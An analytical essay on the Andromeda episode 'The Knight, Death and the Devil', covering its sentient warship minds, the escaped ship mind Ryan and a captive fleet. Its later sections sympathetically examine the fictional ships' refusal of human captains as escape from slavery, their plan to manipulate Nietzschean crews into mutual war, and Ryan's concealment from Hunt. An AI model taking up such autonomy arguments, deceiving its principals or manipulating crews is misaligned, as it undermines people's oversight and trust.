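# Andromeda's "The Knight, Death and the Devil" and its surviving AI warship minds

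## The series, its warship minds and the making of the episode

"The Knight, Death and the Devil" is the twentieth episode of the second season of *Gene Roddenberry's Andromeda*, a space opera that ran for 110 episodes between October 2000 and May 2005. In it, starship captain Dylan Hunt learns that a fleet of warships from his fallen nation has survived for three centuries in an enemy prison system. The ships are conscious and do not want to have captains again.

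The series grew out of unused material by Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, who died in 1991. His widow, Majel Barrett, was one of its executive producers. Robert Hewitt Wolfe, who had written for *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, developed it for television and was its head writer until the autumn of 2001. The series clearly resembles *Star Trek*, and the SF Encyclopedia calls Hunt's state "Federation-like" and its fleet "Starfleet-like". The main difference is that in *Andromeda* both have been gone for about 300 years when the main story begins.

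### The Commonwealth and its fall

The Systems Commonwealth was a state that spanned three galaxies. Its founders, a species called the Vedrans, discovered slipstream, the only means of faster-than-light travel in the series, and at first used it for conquest. According to Wolfe, in Christian's (2000) TrekToday news report *New 'Andromeda' Details Revealed*, the Vedrans fought everybody for a couple of centuries and ruled what they conquered as an empire. He said they reformed it into the Commonwealth when they found that making everybody follow their rules was not working.

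The High Guard was the Commonwealth's armed forces. In the last years before the fall, it was fighting the Magog, a predatory species that lays its eggs in living victims. The Commonwealth made peace by ceding the Magog a world that belonged to the Nietzscheans, genetically engineered humans who live in clans called prides. In response, the prides secretly prepared a revolt. The New Systems Commonwealth Wiki, a fan encyclopaedia, dates their first attack to 9784 in the Commonwealth calendar and the final collapse to 9786. The Nietzscheans then quarrelled among themselves and never built an empire. By Hunt's time, the most powerful pride is the Drago-Kazov, which holds the captured High Guard ships in a star system called Tartarus.

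Hunt missed all of this. The revolt's first attack caught his ship, the Andromeda Ascendant, and he ordered the crew off and tried to escape by swinging her around a nearby black hole. His first officer, a Nietzschean named Gaheris Rhade, killed the pilot and tried to kill Hunt. Hunt killed him, but by then the ship had strayed to the edge of the event horizon, where time slows almost to a stop. According to the New Systems Commonwealth Wiki's *Andromeda Ascendant*, three hundred years passed outside while less than three seconds passed aboard. A salvage crew eventually hauled the ship out and tried to claim her, but Hunt persuaded them to join him. They included the pilot Beka Valentine, the engineer Seamus Harper and a Nietzschean mercenary, Tyr Anasazi.

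From then on, Hunt tries to restore the Commonwealth by getting worlds to sign a new charter. Only six sign in the first season. In that season's finale, the crew runs into the Magog Worldship, twenty linked planets carrying trillions of Magog, which will reach inhabited space within a few years. After that, many more governments become interested. The charter needs fifty signatures, and when this episode begins Hunt is one short. While he, Tyr and the ship's android look for the lost fleet, Beka has to win over the fiftieth world, whose representatives would rather talk to Hunt.

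Summaries differ on how close the episode brings Hunt to forming the new Commonwealth. Simkl's *Andromeda season 2 episode 20 Recap and FAQ* describes the new Commonwealth as formed by the end of the episode. But the signing ceremony takes place two episodes later, in the season finale, so Hunt has probably only secured the last promise he needed. He is therefore asking the warships to take captains again when the state that once commanded them is gone and its replacement has no signed charter.

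### What a ship mind is

A conscious artificial intelligence, here called a ship mind, runs each High Guard warship. The series' own term is "Artificial Intelligence Entity". The *Glossary of the High Guard*, background material preserved on a fan site, defines these entities as "sentient quantum computer systems at the heart of each High Guard starship". Its term for their hardware, "self-enforcing Feynman Influence Processors", is invented jargon. Its entries on command are more useful because they explain how ship minds and officers divide the work.

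When several ships fight together, their minds negotiate which ship will do what, within limits set by established doctrine, the rules of engagement and their commanders' intent. Commander's intent is a real military term for a statement of what a commander wants to achieve, which leaves subordinates to work out the means. The glossary also defines "speed of command" as the rate at which a ship completes a full cycle of operations, which depends on the experience of both the commander and the ship mind. The fleet is therefore designed for a commander and a ship mind working together. A ship mind whose commander has died still has doctrine and rules of engagement, but no commander's intent to follow.

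*Andromeda*'s writers had some professional help with this vocabulary. Ashley Edward Miller, one of the episode's two writers, was a consultant on combat operations for the US Navy and was working for the Pentagon when Wolfe hired him. *'Andromeda' Military Intelligence* (Christian, 2000) excerpts an interview in which Wolfe explained this.

A ship mind controls everything aboard. *Step aboard the Andromeda Ascendant*, a virtual tour written in the voice of Hunt's ship, lists life support, scientific research and combat among her functions. She gives her captain and crew the information and analysis they need to make decisions, and the means to carry them out. She can also occupy dozens of robot bodies at once, from drones the size of insects to machines for planetary warfare, talking through some while making repairs with others. Before the fall about 4,500 people served aboard, by the fan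 wiki's count. Hunt gets by with a handful because the ship has automated much of what they did. She says in the tour that she lost many friends in the war and seems to be one of the last of her kind, if not the last. The news from Tartarus would mean that dozens of her kind are still alive.

She appears to the crew in three forms, all played by Lexa Doig: a face on the ship's screens, a hologram, and an android called Rommie. An avatar is any humanoid body or image through which a ship mind deals with people. Wolfe had planned most of this before the first broadcast. *Introducing Ms Andromeda Ascendant* (Christian, 2000) relays a May 2000 interview in which he listed the screen, the hologram, the ship's voice and some plainly mechanical androids, and promised a human-looking body later. In the story, Harper builds that body.

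The three are one mind, but an encyclopaedia article on the ship, *Andromeda Ascendant*, notes that each has a distinct personality built on the same root and that they sometimes argue. Jammer's Reviews describes a first-season scene in which the android, the hologram and the screen image debate in a corridor whether a starship can be in love and still do her job. An avatar can also leave the ship, so Rommie can go to Tartarus with Hunt while the Andromeda Ascendant stays behind with Beka.

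A ship mind has both civil and military standing. On the civil side, Wolfe told a convention audience in early 2000 that the Commonwealth had granted the ship rights as a person, as it did for basically anything that reached a certain level of sentience, and that the ship had a full emotional range (Christian, 2000, *Wolfe Talks More 'Andromeda'*). He was describing plans for a series that had not yet started filming, so his remarks are good evidence of his intentions but weaker evidence of what the episodes show.

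According to the encyclopaedia article, High Guard ship minds count as officers in their own crews. The fan wiki describes how Andromeda became one. After four years of construction, her builders sent the ship to the Commonwealth's capital, where a "Sentience ceremony" marked the installation of her mind. The High Guard then formally commissioned the mind in front of the Empress and a fleet admiral, and gave command of the ship to a living officer, Fatima Novarro. Hunt is Andromeda's third captain. The wiki cites no episode for the ceremony, which may come from the series' published background material.

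A ship mind is legally a person and holds an officer's rank, and the warship is her body, but someone else commands it. Andromeda does not seem to mind, and the encyclopaedia article treats her emotional attachment to Hunt as somewhat unusual among ships. The minds at Tartarus, who have had no captains for three hundred years, consider the same arrangement slavery.

### Why a warship needs a pilot

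The one thing a ship mind does badly is pilot through slipstream, which Wolfe explained at the same convention. A ship first moves well away from stars and planets, to where space is as flat as possible. It then generates an enormous gravity well, which opens a rift into a place where strings connect everything to everything else, with more strings running to bigger objects. The ship passes through, latches onto a string and rides it. The strings keep changing, so the pilot has to keep deciding which way to go, relying on instinct. Wolfe compared this to surfing and described it as closer to an art than a science.

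In the series, a ship mind has a 50 per cent chance of choosing the correct path, and a living pilot has a 99 per cent chance. If those are the odds for a whole one-way journey, a ship mind has a 25 per cent chance of completing a round trip, compared with 98 per cent for a living pilot. If they apply to each fork along the way, a living pilot gets through ten forks about nine times in ten, and a ship mind about once in a thousand. The series also hints that a living pilot's act of choosing makes a path the right one, which would explain why a warship's computing power doesn't help.

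BingeBooks' *Gene Roddenberry's Andromeda The Attitude of Silence*, an extract from a tie-in novel, restricts the talent for slipstream travel to humans. This does not fit the series, in which the Vedrans travelled by slipstream long before they met any humans. The pilot whom Rhade killed was also non-human, a member of an insect-like species called the Than.

Andromeda herself once had to travel without a crew. According to the fan wiki, before Hunt's time the High Guard sent her on a secret mission to find where the Magog came from. The Magog boarded her and killed the whole crew. Badly damaged, she entered slipstream alone and wandered there for several months before she found a way out. By then she was insane, and she nearly attacked the first ship she detected. The Commonwealth repaired her and wiped her memory of the mission. So a ship mind can enter slipstream alone and may come out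 again, but she cannot be sure where, when or in what state.

Fuel is much less of a problem. According to the wiki, Andromeda can operate for about 60 days in battle conditions on full tanks, and indefinitely if she stops to collect hydrogen from a gas giant and process it aboard. She controls her weapons and drones directly. Without a pilot, however, she has no dependable way to reach another star. The wiki puts her speed in ordinary space at 40 per cent or more of the speed of light with people aboard, and at 40 per cent she would take ten years to reach a star four light years away. A crewless warship can therefore fight and last for centuries, but it will spend nearly all of that time in one place. Whatever the ships at Tartarus think of captains, anyone who wants them to go somewhere has to put living beings on board.

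### Making the episode

Miller and his writing partner Zack Stentz wrote the script, and Richard Flower directed it, according to IMDb's *The Knight, Death and the Devil*. Its production code is 218. The Headhunter's Holosuite Wiki dates the broadcast to Monday, 29 April 2002, while SciFi Stream's *The Knight, Death, and the Devil* gives Saturday, 4 May. The dates can both be right, because American stations bought the series in syndication and did not all show it on the same day. The Monday is probably the start of the week in which the episode aired.

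Michael Hurst, who co-starred with Kevin Sorbo in *Hercules: The Legendary Journeys*, plays Ryan, a ship mind who escaped from Tartarus and knows where the others are. Sorbo plays Hunt. Christopher Judge, best known from *Stargate SG-1*, also guest-stars. In an IMDb review, a viewer praises him as "the avatar of a once powerful warship" but doesn't name the ship. He may well be the avatar of the Achilles, the most important captive ship in Simkl's recap, but neither the review nor the recap connects the two.

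Wolfe left the series before this episode went into production. He departed in late September 2001, while the company was making the season's twelfth episode, "Ouroboros", and announced it on 23 November. *Robert Hewitt Wolfe Departs 'Andromeda'* (Lisa, 2001) attributes his departure to a creative conflict over the show's direction, as Wolfe wanted a complex story that developed across episodes. The usual account is that the producers wanted self-contained adventures that a casual viewer could follow. Wolfe is still credited as developer and executive producer on this episode, but the credit is weak evidence that he worked on it. A week after the announcement, the series' co-producer, Ethlie Ann Vare, told SyFy Portal that worries about the show's stability were valid and that turnover among writers was the surest way for a series to lose its internal logic.

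The second half of the season drifted away from the restoration of the Commonwealth. David Sluss, who reviewed the series as it aired, thought that "The Fair Unknown", two episodes before this one, might be the last episode to follow the original storyline. His season guide in *Gene Roddenberry's Andromeda* does not review "The Knight, Death and the Devil". He may have judged this a little early, since the episode brings in both the fiftieth world and the old High Guard.

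The episode is also the work of Miller and Stentz, whom Wolfe had picked. In an interview with Reznik, in *From Andromeda to Asgard*, Miller recalled that the pair pitched seven stories in January 2000, sold about five of them on the spot, and wrote all seven over three seasons. He did not mention whether this episode was one of them. He said Wolfe had a lasting influence on everything the pair wrote, but he did not discuss ship minds or their captains. According to the credits, Miller and Stentz had already devised the story of "The Mathematics of Tears", in which Hunt finds a derelict High Guard ship with a deranged mind. A year after Tartarus, they wrote "Day of Judgement, Day of Wrath", about another warship that had gone mad alone.

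## Ryan, the ship mind that escaped and did not return

Ryan is the avatar of the Clarion's Call, a High Guard transport for Lancer Corps soldiers. He is the only captive known to have escaped from Tartarus, and he never sent anyone back for the others. Most of the details below about his past come from a fan-written article, the New Systems Commonwealth Wiki's *Clarion's Call*, because the published episode summaries are short and mostly start at the casino where Hunt finds him.

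### Capture and dissection

Before the fall, the Clarion's Call and the Andromeda Ascendant saved a group of refugees on a mission together. According to the Spanish summary on TheTVDB, an episode database, they were together at Tarn-Vedra, the Vedrans' home world, and Rommie still remembers him.

Ryan's commanding officer, presumably Major Iskander Kassad (the only commander the wiki lists), was a Nietzschean who joined the revolt. He disabled the ship mind, leaving Ryan conscious but trapped in a ship he could no longer control, and then suffocated the entire crew while Ryan watched. A ship mind normally runs the life support, so the officer probably killed the crew with part of Ryan's own body.

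Ryan's ship, the Clarion's Call, was betrayed by its captain, whereas Andromeda was betrayed by her Nietzschean first officer. Ryan therefore had good reason to be wary of captains even before the Drago-Kazov got hold of him.

Ryan's captors took him to Tartarus and tried to delete his mind. When that failed, they spent most of ten years dissecting him to find a way to subdue ship minds. A warship is of little use to a crew if its mind wants to kill them, and a method that worked on Ryan would probably have worked on the other prisoners too. The captors found nothing, which protected every ship in the system. It isn't clear whether they failed because Ryan resisted or because of how his mind was designed.

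### The escape and the reprisal

The imprisoned ships pooled components to build a single slipstream drive, which suggests that none of them had a working one. It could move only one ship, and they chose the Clarion's Call. The wiki gives no reason for the choice. They may have chosen it because it was a troop transport and could bring back many living people, since the other ships would need pilots to leave.

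Ryan had no pilot either, so he had only an even chance of finding his way. The others were risking their spare parts on him as well as his life.

To punish the remaining prisoners, the Drago-Kazov took two cargo ships from the prison and "ripped them apart... slowly" in front of the rest, according to the New Systems Commonwealth Wiki. Although they still could not erase a ship mind, they could destroy the ship that housed it. They presumably spared the warships because they hoped to use them and valued the cargo ships less.

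Ryan got lost in slipstream and wandered for a century before he came back into normal space, where a group of Nightsiders found him. They converted the Clarion's Call into a casino drift ("drift" is the series' word for a space station). The salvage dealer who hired Beka to haul Andromeda away from the black hole is also a Nightsider.

The dissection and the century in slipstream account for about 110 of the 300 years between the fall and Hunt's arrival. Ryan spent the other 190 or so either at Tartarus, before the escape, or with the Nightsiders. The wiki does not date the escape, so his time at the casino could have lasted anywhere from a few years to most of two centuries. The length of his stay matters a good deal for how harshly to judge him.

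### What the prisoners sent him to do

The New Systems Commonwealth Wiki gives two accounts of Ryan's mission. In the body of the article, he leaves Tartarus to search for help. The notes at the end describe a much more devious plan, in which he was supposed to contact Nietzschean prides.

The Nietzschean prides had been quarrelling since the fall, and any of them would have wanted a fleet of High Guard warships. Ryan would tell them about the fleet. They would come and put crews aboard, and the ships would encourage those crews to use them in battle until the prides had destroyed one another. The plan would also have given the ships pilots, because Nietzscheans can navigate slipstream.

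These accounts may describe the same plan. The High Guard no longer existed, so the prisoners had no friendly force to call, and "help" may loosely mean enemies they hoped to exploit. The version in the notes is probably closer to the episode, because it is specific and an editor would be unlikely to invent something so odd, though the article cites no dialogue for either version.

Ryan abandoned a rescue if he was fetching help, but if he was luring the prides, he failed to start a war. A war fought with dozens of High Guard warships would have killed a great many people besides the guards at Tartarus. The wiki article attributes his flight to self-doubt and a wish to avoid further conflict. Nothing in the wiki suggests that he refused the mission on moral grounds, though a ship mind might have done so.

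According to the notes, the ship's name is also ironic. A clarion is a medieval trumpet, and its call suggests an unambiguous, moral summons to arms. Ryan never sounded the call, and the prides he was meant to summon had no moral cause.

DVD Talk's reviewer describes the ships at Tartarus as relics "in hiding" whose minds were abandoned long ago. This is probably a misremembering, because in nearly every other account the Drago-Kazov hold the ships, and Ryan would have had nothing to escape from if they were merely hiding.

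### How Hunt takes him

Hunt, Rommie and Tyr travel to the casino in the Eureka Maru, Beka's salvage ship. In Simkl's recap, Harper's group seems to go instead, but TV Guide's *Andromeda Season 2 Episodes* and the Spanish summary both name Hunt, Rommie and Tyr. Hunt is looking for a Nietzschean system full of High Guard ships and thinks Ryan may know where it is. Hunt has received reports that the casino holds Ryan captive and displays him to tourists.

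Hunt arrives to find Ryan working as the casino's doorman, and identifies himself as a High Guard officer. Ryan denies his own identity at some point in the encounter. He wants neither to get involved nor to run away, so Hunt kidnaps him.

Other accounts disagree about how far Hunt planned this. In a Russian summary on TheTVDB, the Maru goes to the casino to steal the avatar. On the back of a trading card reproduced by Comic Collector Live, the crew "come upon" the ship, apparently by chance, and forcibly remove Ryan before questioning him. The Spanish summary is the fullest and can explain why the others differ. Hunt may have planned to break a prisoner out and then gone ahead after the prisoner declined. IMDb's plot summary puts "rescue" in quotation marks.

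Ryan's refusal may not have been entirely free. The Nightsiders owned the ship that was his body and put him on show for customers, so he may have had little practice saying what he wanted. But his refusal removed the simplest justification for taking him, which was that he would want to go.

In the Spanish summary, Ryan bewilders Rommie, not Hunt. She can't understand why Ryan did not want to leave of his own accord. She thinks a High Guard ship mind should be glad to meet a High Guard captain after three centuries. She had also believed that she might be the last of her kind, but the old comrade she found wanted nothing to do with the High Guard.

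Her own months alone in slipstream had also driven her mad, but the Commonwealth still existed then and could repair her. Ryan was lost for a hundred years, and when he came out there was nobody left to repair him.

### Whether an officer may compel him

Hunt's best claim on Ryan is that nobody ever discharged him. High Guard ship minds count as officers, and Hunt is a High Guard captain. The trading card and DVD Talk's review both call the Clarion's Call "decommissioned", but the word seems to mean only that she was out of service. After the fall there was no High Guard left to decommission a ship, and the group of Nightsiders who installed a casino aboard her had no authority to do it.

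Hunt has arrested an absent officer if Ryan's commission is still in force, and otherwise he has abducted a civilian. The Commonwealth recognised ship minds as persons, at least in Wolfe's plans for the series, so Hunt can't claim he was recovering government property.

A commission is a relationship with a state, and the Commonwealth ended three hundred years ago. Hunt treats his own commission as binding, but in his experience the Commonwealth fell only a couple of years earlier, and he chose to keep serving it when he could have taken its collapse as a release. Ryan had the same choice and took the release. It is hard to see what gives Hunt the authority to decide for him, particularly as the new Commonwealth has no signed charter yet.

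Hunt has a better case if all he wants is information. Ryan knows where the Drago-Kazov are holding more than fifty conscious beings, and making him talk is a smaller imposition than making him serve. But Hunt's motives are mixed. In a Czech summary on TheTVDB, he wants the ships because they could form the core of the new Commonwealth. The most urgent reason for haste, that the Drago-Kazov have finally found a way to erase ship minds, comes up in most accounts only after he reaches the fleet. Hunt also goes beyond questioning Ryan by taking him along to Tartarus.

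The abduction also harmed Ryan more than it would have harmed a human doorman, because Hunt in effect separated him for good from the ship that was his original body. According to the New Systems Commonwealth Wiki, that ship stayed in Nightsider hands and the Commonwealth made no recorded attempt to reclaim it. Ryan later recovers his sense of duty and takes over another warship, the Wrath of Achilles, but that doesn't mean he consented to the abduction at the casino.

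### Whether Ryan deserted

The other ships consider Ryan a traitor, according to TheTVDB's Italian summary. TV Guide notes that his history with the fleet causes difficulties once Hunt finds the ships.

Ryan's fault was failing to finish the job that his fellow prisoners, the other ships, had given him, and "desertion" is not quite the right word for that. American military law defines desertion as unauthorised absence with the intention of staying away for good, or as leaving to avoid hazardous duty. Ryan had permission to leave Tartarus, and the other prisoners built the drive for him. Escaping was no offence either, since armed forces generally expect prisoners of war to escape if they can. But he owed it to the other ships to finish the job, whether or not the Commonwealth still existed. Hunt's authority over him is doubtful, but theirs is much less so, because he had accepted their help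 and left them to face the consequences.

Ryan's trauma is a serious excuse for not returning. He had watched his captain murder everyone in his care, his captors had then cut him up for a decade, and after that he was lost in slipstream for a century. According to the New Systems Commonwealth Wiki, this left him unsure of his abilities as a High Guard starship. He had some reason for doubt, since he had failed, through no fault of his own, to protect his crew and had then failed to navigate. He also may not have known about the two cargo ships, since the Drago-Kazov destroyed them after he left.

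The risk of slipstream travel excuses Ryan's failure to return less than it seems to. He had come out of slipstream alive, and going back meant another even chance of getting lost, perhaps for another century, so nobody could blame him much for declining. But the plan did not require him to go back alone. If he was meant to alert the prides, he only had to reach one of them, and its pilots could have done the rest. Once the casino opened, he also had a steady supply of visitors who had all arrived with living pilots, and any of them could have carried a message.

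He might have had good reasons not to send one. A gambler who learned the location of dozens of unclaimed warships might have sold it to someone worse than the Drago-Kazov. That risk would justify caution, perhaps for years, but it would not explain well why he did nothing for most of two centuries, if he was at the casino that long.

According to a viewer's review on IMDb, Ryan has not been entirely honest about how he escaped when the other ships couldn't, but the review doesn't reveal what he concealed. In the Spanish summary, he tells Hunt's party that he managed to escape from Tartarus. He most likely left out that the other ships gave up their own parts so that he could go. If so, he hid the fact that turned his escape into an obligation. That suggests he felt guilty, though people who have survived a massacre often feel guilty about things that were not their fault. His dishonesty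 also harmed Hunt, who brought him to Tartarus as a guide without knowing how the prisoners would receive him.

Ryan doesn't seem to be at fault for getting lost, but he seems at least partly to blame for what he did afterwards. How much blame he deserves depends on how long he stayed at the casino and what he was still capable of, neither of which is clear from the wiki's account.

### The soldier's mind and Dürer's knight

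The episode opens with a quotation from an Admiral Constanza Stark, dated 9762, twenty-two years before the Nietzschean revolt. TheTVDB gives it in Spanish, which translates roughly as "a soldier's first battlefield is always his own mind." This would be a metaphor about fear for a human soldier, but it is also literally true for Ryan, because his captain disabled his mind and the Drago-Kazov tried to delete it, then spent most of ten years looking for another way to subdue it. He survived all of this, but his own fear kept him at the casino door.

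The title comes from a 1513 copper engraving by the German artist Albrecht Dürer. According to the same Spanish page, a knight rides towards a castle on a hill, which stands for virtue. Death, also on horseback, shows him an hourglass, and a smiling devil lurks behind. The knight rides past without looking at either, supposedly because he is stronger than they are. Symbols of zeal, wisdom and justice accompany him.

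None of the summaries or reviews cited here matches the three figures to characters. Hunt is the obvious knight, since he keeps working towards a restored Commonwealth whatever anyone tells him, and the Drago-Kazov's new means of erasure could represent Death. The devil is harder to identify. Ryan could also be the knight, though he looked at Death and the devil and then stopped riding for a very long time. The opening quotation fits him better than Hunt, who has few doubts to overcome.

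## The imprisoned fleet and its refusal of new captains

Ryan guides Hunt, Rommie and Tyr to Tartarus in the Eureka Maru, and they find 53 captive ships there. The French summary on TheTVDB and the trading card on Comic Collector Live give this figure, while other accounts give only "more than fifty". If the count excludes ships already lost, the Drago-Kazov once held at least 56, since Ryan escaped and the Drago-Kazov then tore two cargo ships apart.

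Both sources also call the ships abandoned. The Commonwealth never came for them, but the Drago-Kazov had not forgotten them. The guards seem to be away when the Maru arrives, since IMDb's plot summary says the Nietzscheans are on their way back. It isn't clear what kept the ships there. They had given up parts for Ryan's slipstream drive, but at 40 per cent of the speed of light a warship could have covered 120 light years in three centuries without slipstream. The Drago-Kazov had presumably crippled the engines or kept a close watch for most of that time.

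Not all the prisoners are warships, but those that are would greatly strengthen Hunt's position. According to TV Tropes, a High Guard ship of the line can wreck the civilisation of an Earth-like planet in under two minutes with conventional weapons. Andromeda, a fairly standard example, also carried forty nova bombs, each able to destroy a star. The new Commonwealth did not launch its own starship until the following season, and saboteurs destroyed it almost at once.

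Hunt was also at war. According to the online episode guide *Andromeda*, nine episodes earlier a Nietzschean pride called the Sabra-Jaguar had invoked the Commonwealth's mutual defence pact and drawn him into its war with the Drago-Kazov. The ships at Tartarus might therefore go almost straight from prison to the front.

Ryan was a very poor choice of guide because the ships regarded him as a traitor. They may have sent him to fetch whole Nietzschean prides, but he came back at least a century late with only a High Guard captain and one Nietzschean.

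### The eraser

The Drago-Kazov did not learn how to erase ship minds from their work on Ryan, but they have found a way by the time Hunt arrives. According to the Russian summary on TheTVDB, this discovery prompts them to take all the ships for their own use. Erasure would kill a ship's mind, the only person aboard, and leave the hull, engines and weapons intact.

The ships most likely mean what they say when they refuse to leave. The German summary on the same site instead attributes their refusal to manipulation by somebody, in which case Hunt could not learn from it what they really wanted. But no other account mentions tampering, and it fits badly with the captors' long failure to subdue ship minds.

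### Whether having a captain is slavery

According to TheTVDB's Dutch summary, the ships feel that having captains again would make them slaves again. The guide *Andromeda* reports that they demand autonomy. The summaries don't explain the ships' reasoning further, so the case for it has to come from what the series establishes elsewhere about ship minds.

At first glance, "slavery" seems too strong a word. The High Guard commissioned ship minds as officers, and all officers take orders. Hunt, for example, took orders from admirals without being their slave.

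But Hunt chose to join the High Guard and could have resigned and gone home. A ship mind's builders made her for the service, and she would have to take a warship with her if she left. The fan wiki describes how Andromeda received her commission but not how she could resign it.

A captain may also have a power over a ship mind that no officer has over a human subordinate. Ryan's captain cut him off from his own body and then used it to kill the crew. If other captains could do the same, a ship mind's safety depended on its captain's character. The kindness of most captains would not change this. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. The ships could make the same argument about any captain, even Hunt.

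TV Tropes reports that the High Guard did not let ship minds captain themselves because they tend to go insane without input from captains, crews or other ship minds. The ships at Tartarus have had no captains for three hundred years, but they have had dozens of other ship minds with them, and the summaries give no sign that they are mad. Their history suggests that a ship mind needs company, but that the company doesn't have to be a captain.

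Rommie would presumably disagree with the captive ships, although the summaries record only her bafflement at Ryan. In *Step aboard the Andromeda Ascendant*, she describes how she would run if she were "properly staffed" and looks forward to the Commonwealth's return, as an officer who liked her job might well do. But five episodes before Tartarus, according to the guide *Andromeda*, she worries about what will give her purpose when Hunt dies. The captive ships had already faced that problem and kept going. They might have reassured her, or taken her worry as proof of what captains do to ship minds.

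Tyr's view is harder to establish, since the summaries place him at Tartarus but don't describe him taking part in the debate. DVD Talk describes him as caring nothing for Hunt's cause and putting his own wellbeing first. His quarrel with the Drago-Kazov gave him reason to want them to lose the ships, whoever commanded them afterwards. His presence can't have reassured the prisoners, whom Nietzscheans had held since the fall.

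### Hunt's claim on the fleet

Hunt wants the ships to rejoin the Commonwealth and form a new High Guard fleet. In TheTVDB's Russian summary, he opens negotiations with them. This concedes much of his authority, because a captain sure of it would have given an order.

The ships' old oath gives him only weak support. An officer swears loyalty to a particular state, and a later state can't inherit that loyalty just by taking the same name. Something similar happened to a real fleet after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Ukraine asked Soviet forces on its territory to swear a new oath, rather than claiming that their Soviet oath already bound them to it, and many officers of the Black Sea Fleet refused.

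Hunt could reply that the old state partly survives. Two episodes earlier he met a Vedran admiral, Uxulta, and followed her orders even though it meant leaving her behind. In The New Systems Commonwealth Wiki's *The Fair Unknown*, she tells him that Tarn-Vedra knows about his attempts to restore the Commonwealth and is very proud of him. This is the best evidence that he acts with the old government's approval. But that approval does not give him command of anyone else's ship, and Tarn-Vedra had done nothing for the prisoners in three hundred years.

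Hunt's own conduct also weakens his case, because he treats membership of the new Commonwealth as voluntary. In "Home Fires", earlier in the season, he asked the planet Tarazed to join. Survivors of the old Commonwealth had settled it, and their descendants voted against joining. It is hard to see why the old Commonwealth's officers should not have the same right to refuse. Hunt would also have to explain to ships imprisoned by Nietzscheans why the new Commonwealth includes the Nietzschean Sabra-Jaguar pride.

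Other characters in the series treat the Commonwealth's old agreements as void. According to TV Tropes, Hunt invokes an old protocol to make the Pyrians, a species that never joined the Commonwealth, negotiate with him. They scoff that any treaties expired with the Commonwealth, but they start talking because they are curious about someone using its protocols. The episode is probably "Point of the Spear", which Miller and Stentz wrote a year after Tartarus. Hunt's rank might similarly have persuaded the captive ships to listen to him, without obliging them to obey.

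The ships could also complain that their own side had deserted them. DVD Talk notes that some ship minds have emotions and that theirs is a story of abandonment. Hunt was not to blame for being stuck at a black hole, but he later had one chance to intervene. Epsicokhan (2000), in *Jammer's Review*, describes a first-season episode in which Andromeda travels back nearly 300 years and the crew could change the outcome of a battle between the High Guard and the Nietzscheans. According to DVD Talk, Hunt decides not to tamper with history. He may have been right, but the prisoners suffered because of that history and could fairly hold his decision against him.

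His strongest argument would have been the Magog threat. The Worldship was a few years away, and it endangered everyone, whether or not they had sworn an oath. That is a good reason for the ships to fight, but they could do so as allies without accepting captains.

### Pilots, and a choice made in a hurry

Even if the ships owe Hunt nothing, they need a living pilot to travel reliably through slipstream, but that pilot doesn't have to be their captain. A harbour pilot guides a merchant ship through difficult water while the ship's master normally remains in command. The ships may have seen it this way too. If the wiki's notes on Ryan's mission are right, the ships were willing to take Nietzschean crews aboard as long as they could manipulate them.

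A ship that hired a pilot would still depend on that pilot, who would in turn depend on her for air. The Consensus of Parts, a machine civilisation in the series, avoids asking for anyone's cooperation by navigating slipstream with organic brains kept in jars, according to TV Tropes. The ships at Tartarus had no such means and needed a willing pilot. When Hunt arrived, the only friendly pilots in the system were aboard the Maru, so in practice he could set the terms.

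The eraser further strengthened Hunt's bargaining position. With the Drago-Kazov on their way back, a ship that refused his terms risked death. Hunt had not created the danger, so he was not threatening the ships in the ordinary sense. But a ship's promise to serve for years is poor evidence of what it wants when it has only hours left and no other rescuer.

Under the 1989 International Convention on Salvage, a court may annul or change a salvage contract if a ship's master agreed to it under the influence of danger and its terms are unfair. The convention also provides that people owe no payment for having their lives saved. It generally doesn't apply to warships and has no force at Tartarus, but its principles suit the case rather well. If ship minds are persons, Hunt should have rescued them first and asked them to enlist afterwards. It is unclear from the summaries whether he made the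 rescue conditional on their joining.

### The rescue

Simkl has the fullest account of the escape plan. The crew link the ships' control systems to the Maru, which will lead them into slipstream, so that one living pilot can steer the whole fleet. Beka is away, so the pilot is presumably Hunt or Tyr. If the ships travelled separately, each would have only even odds of finding its way, and about half would probably get lost.

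It isn't clear how ships that had given up slipstream components could make the journey. Perhaps the Maru opens the way for all of them. The plan also requires them to let someone else control their bodies, which is close to what they fear from captains, although it is for one trip and a purpose they share.

The Nietzscheans attack before the fleet is safe. According to The New Systems Commonwealth Wiki, their eraser destroys the avatar of the Wrath of Achilles, one of the most powerful ships in the fleet. Christopher Judge plays the avatar, Achilles. Stargate SG-1 Solutions' *Michael Shanks and Chris Judge to Appear Together in Andromeda* (2002), a news item based on a post by Stentz, confirms the casting and that Achilles dies in the episode.

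The eraser probably destroys the ship's whole mind, not just the body that Judge plays, since otherwise Ryan would have no vacancy to fill. Judge returned to the series a year later as an avatar named Hector. In Stargate SG-1 Solutions' *Shanks Returns to Andromeda* (2003), his fellow guest star Michael Shanks explains that the new characters' core systems "come from the same place" as those of the old ones. Part of Achilles may therefore have survived in another copy, but that would not have helped the ship at Tartarus.

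She is now a warship without a mind. Ryan, an AI whose own ship is a casino, takes her over and uses her to protect the fleet while it escapes. Simkl's recap describes this as Ryan sacrificing himself, but in the same recap Hunt appoints him captain at the end, so he evidently survives. The sacrifice may mean that he risked his life or that he gave up his old ship for good.

The accounts differ on the name of the ship Ryan captains. The New Systems Commonwealth Wiki calls it the Wrath of Achilles and mentions no change of name, while Simkl calls it "the newly named Clarion's Call". Simkl's recap is muddled elsewhere, but a renaming is an odd detail to invent, and it would suit Ryan to give his new body his old name. It would also leave two ships called Clarion's Call, one of which the Nightsiders use for gambling.

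Meanwhile, Beka and Harper win over the fiftieth world, which TheTVDB's Spanish summary names as Kazimir, without revealing that Hunt is away.

### What terms the fleet obtained

The summaries record no agreement between Hunt and the fleet. The guide *Andromeda* reports the demand for autonomy but not his answer. The New Systems Commonwealth Wiki lists the Clarion's Call as "recruited to the Commonwealth once again". This seems to describe Ryan, since the ship of that name stayed with the Nightsiders. The other ships may have enlisted, won the right to command themselves, or left.

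Ryan's appointment is the best clue. Hunt makes Ryan, a ship mind, captain of the ship that Ryan now runs. If the High Guard barred ship minds from captaining themselves, Hunt has broken that rule at least once. This would be a good model for the rest of the fleet, because it keeps the rank of captain but removes the person the ships feared. But Hunt makes the appointment himself, and Ryan had earned it in battle, so it may have been a reward for one officer rather than a new policy. Ryan will still need someone else to fly him through slipstream.

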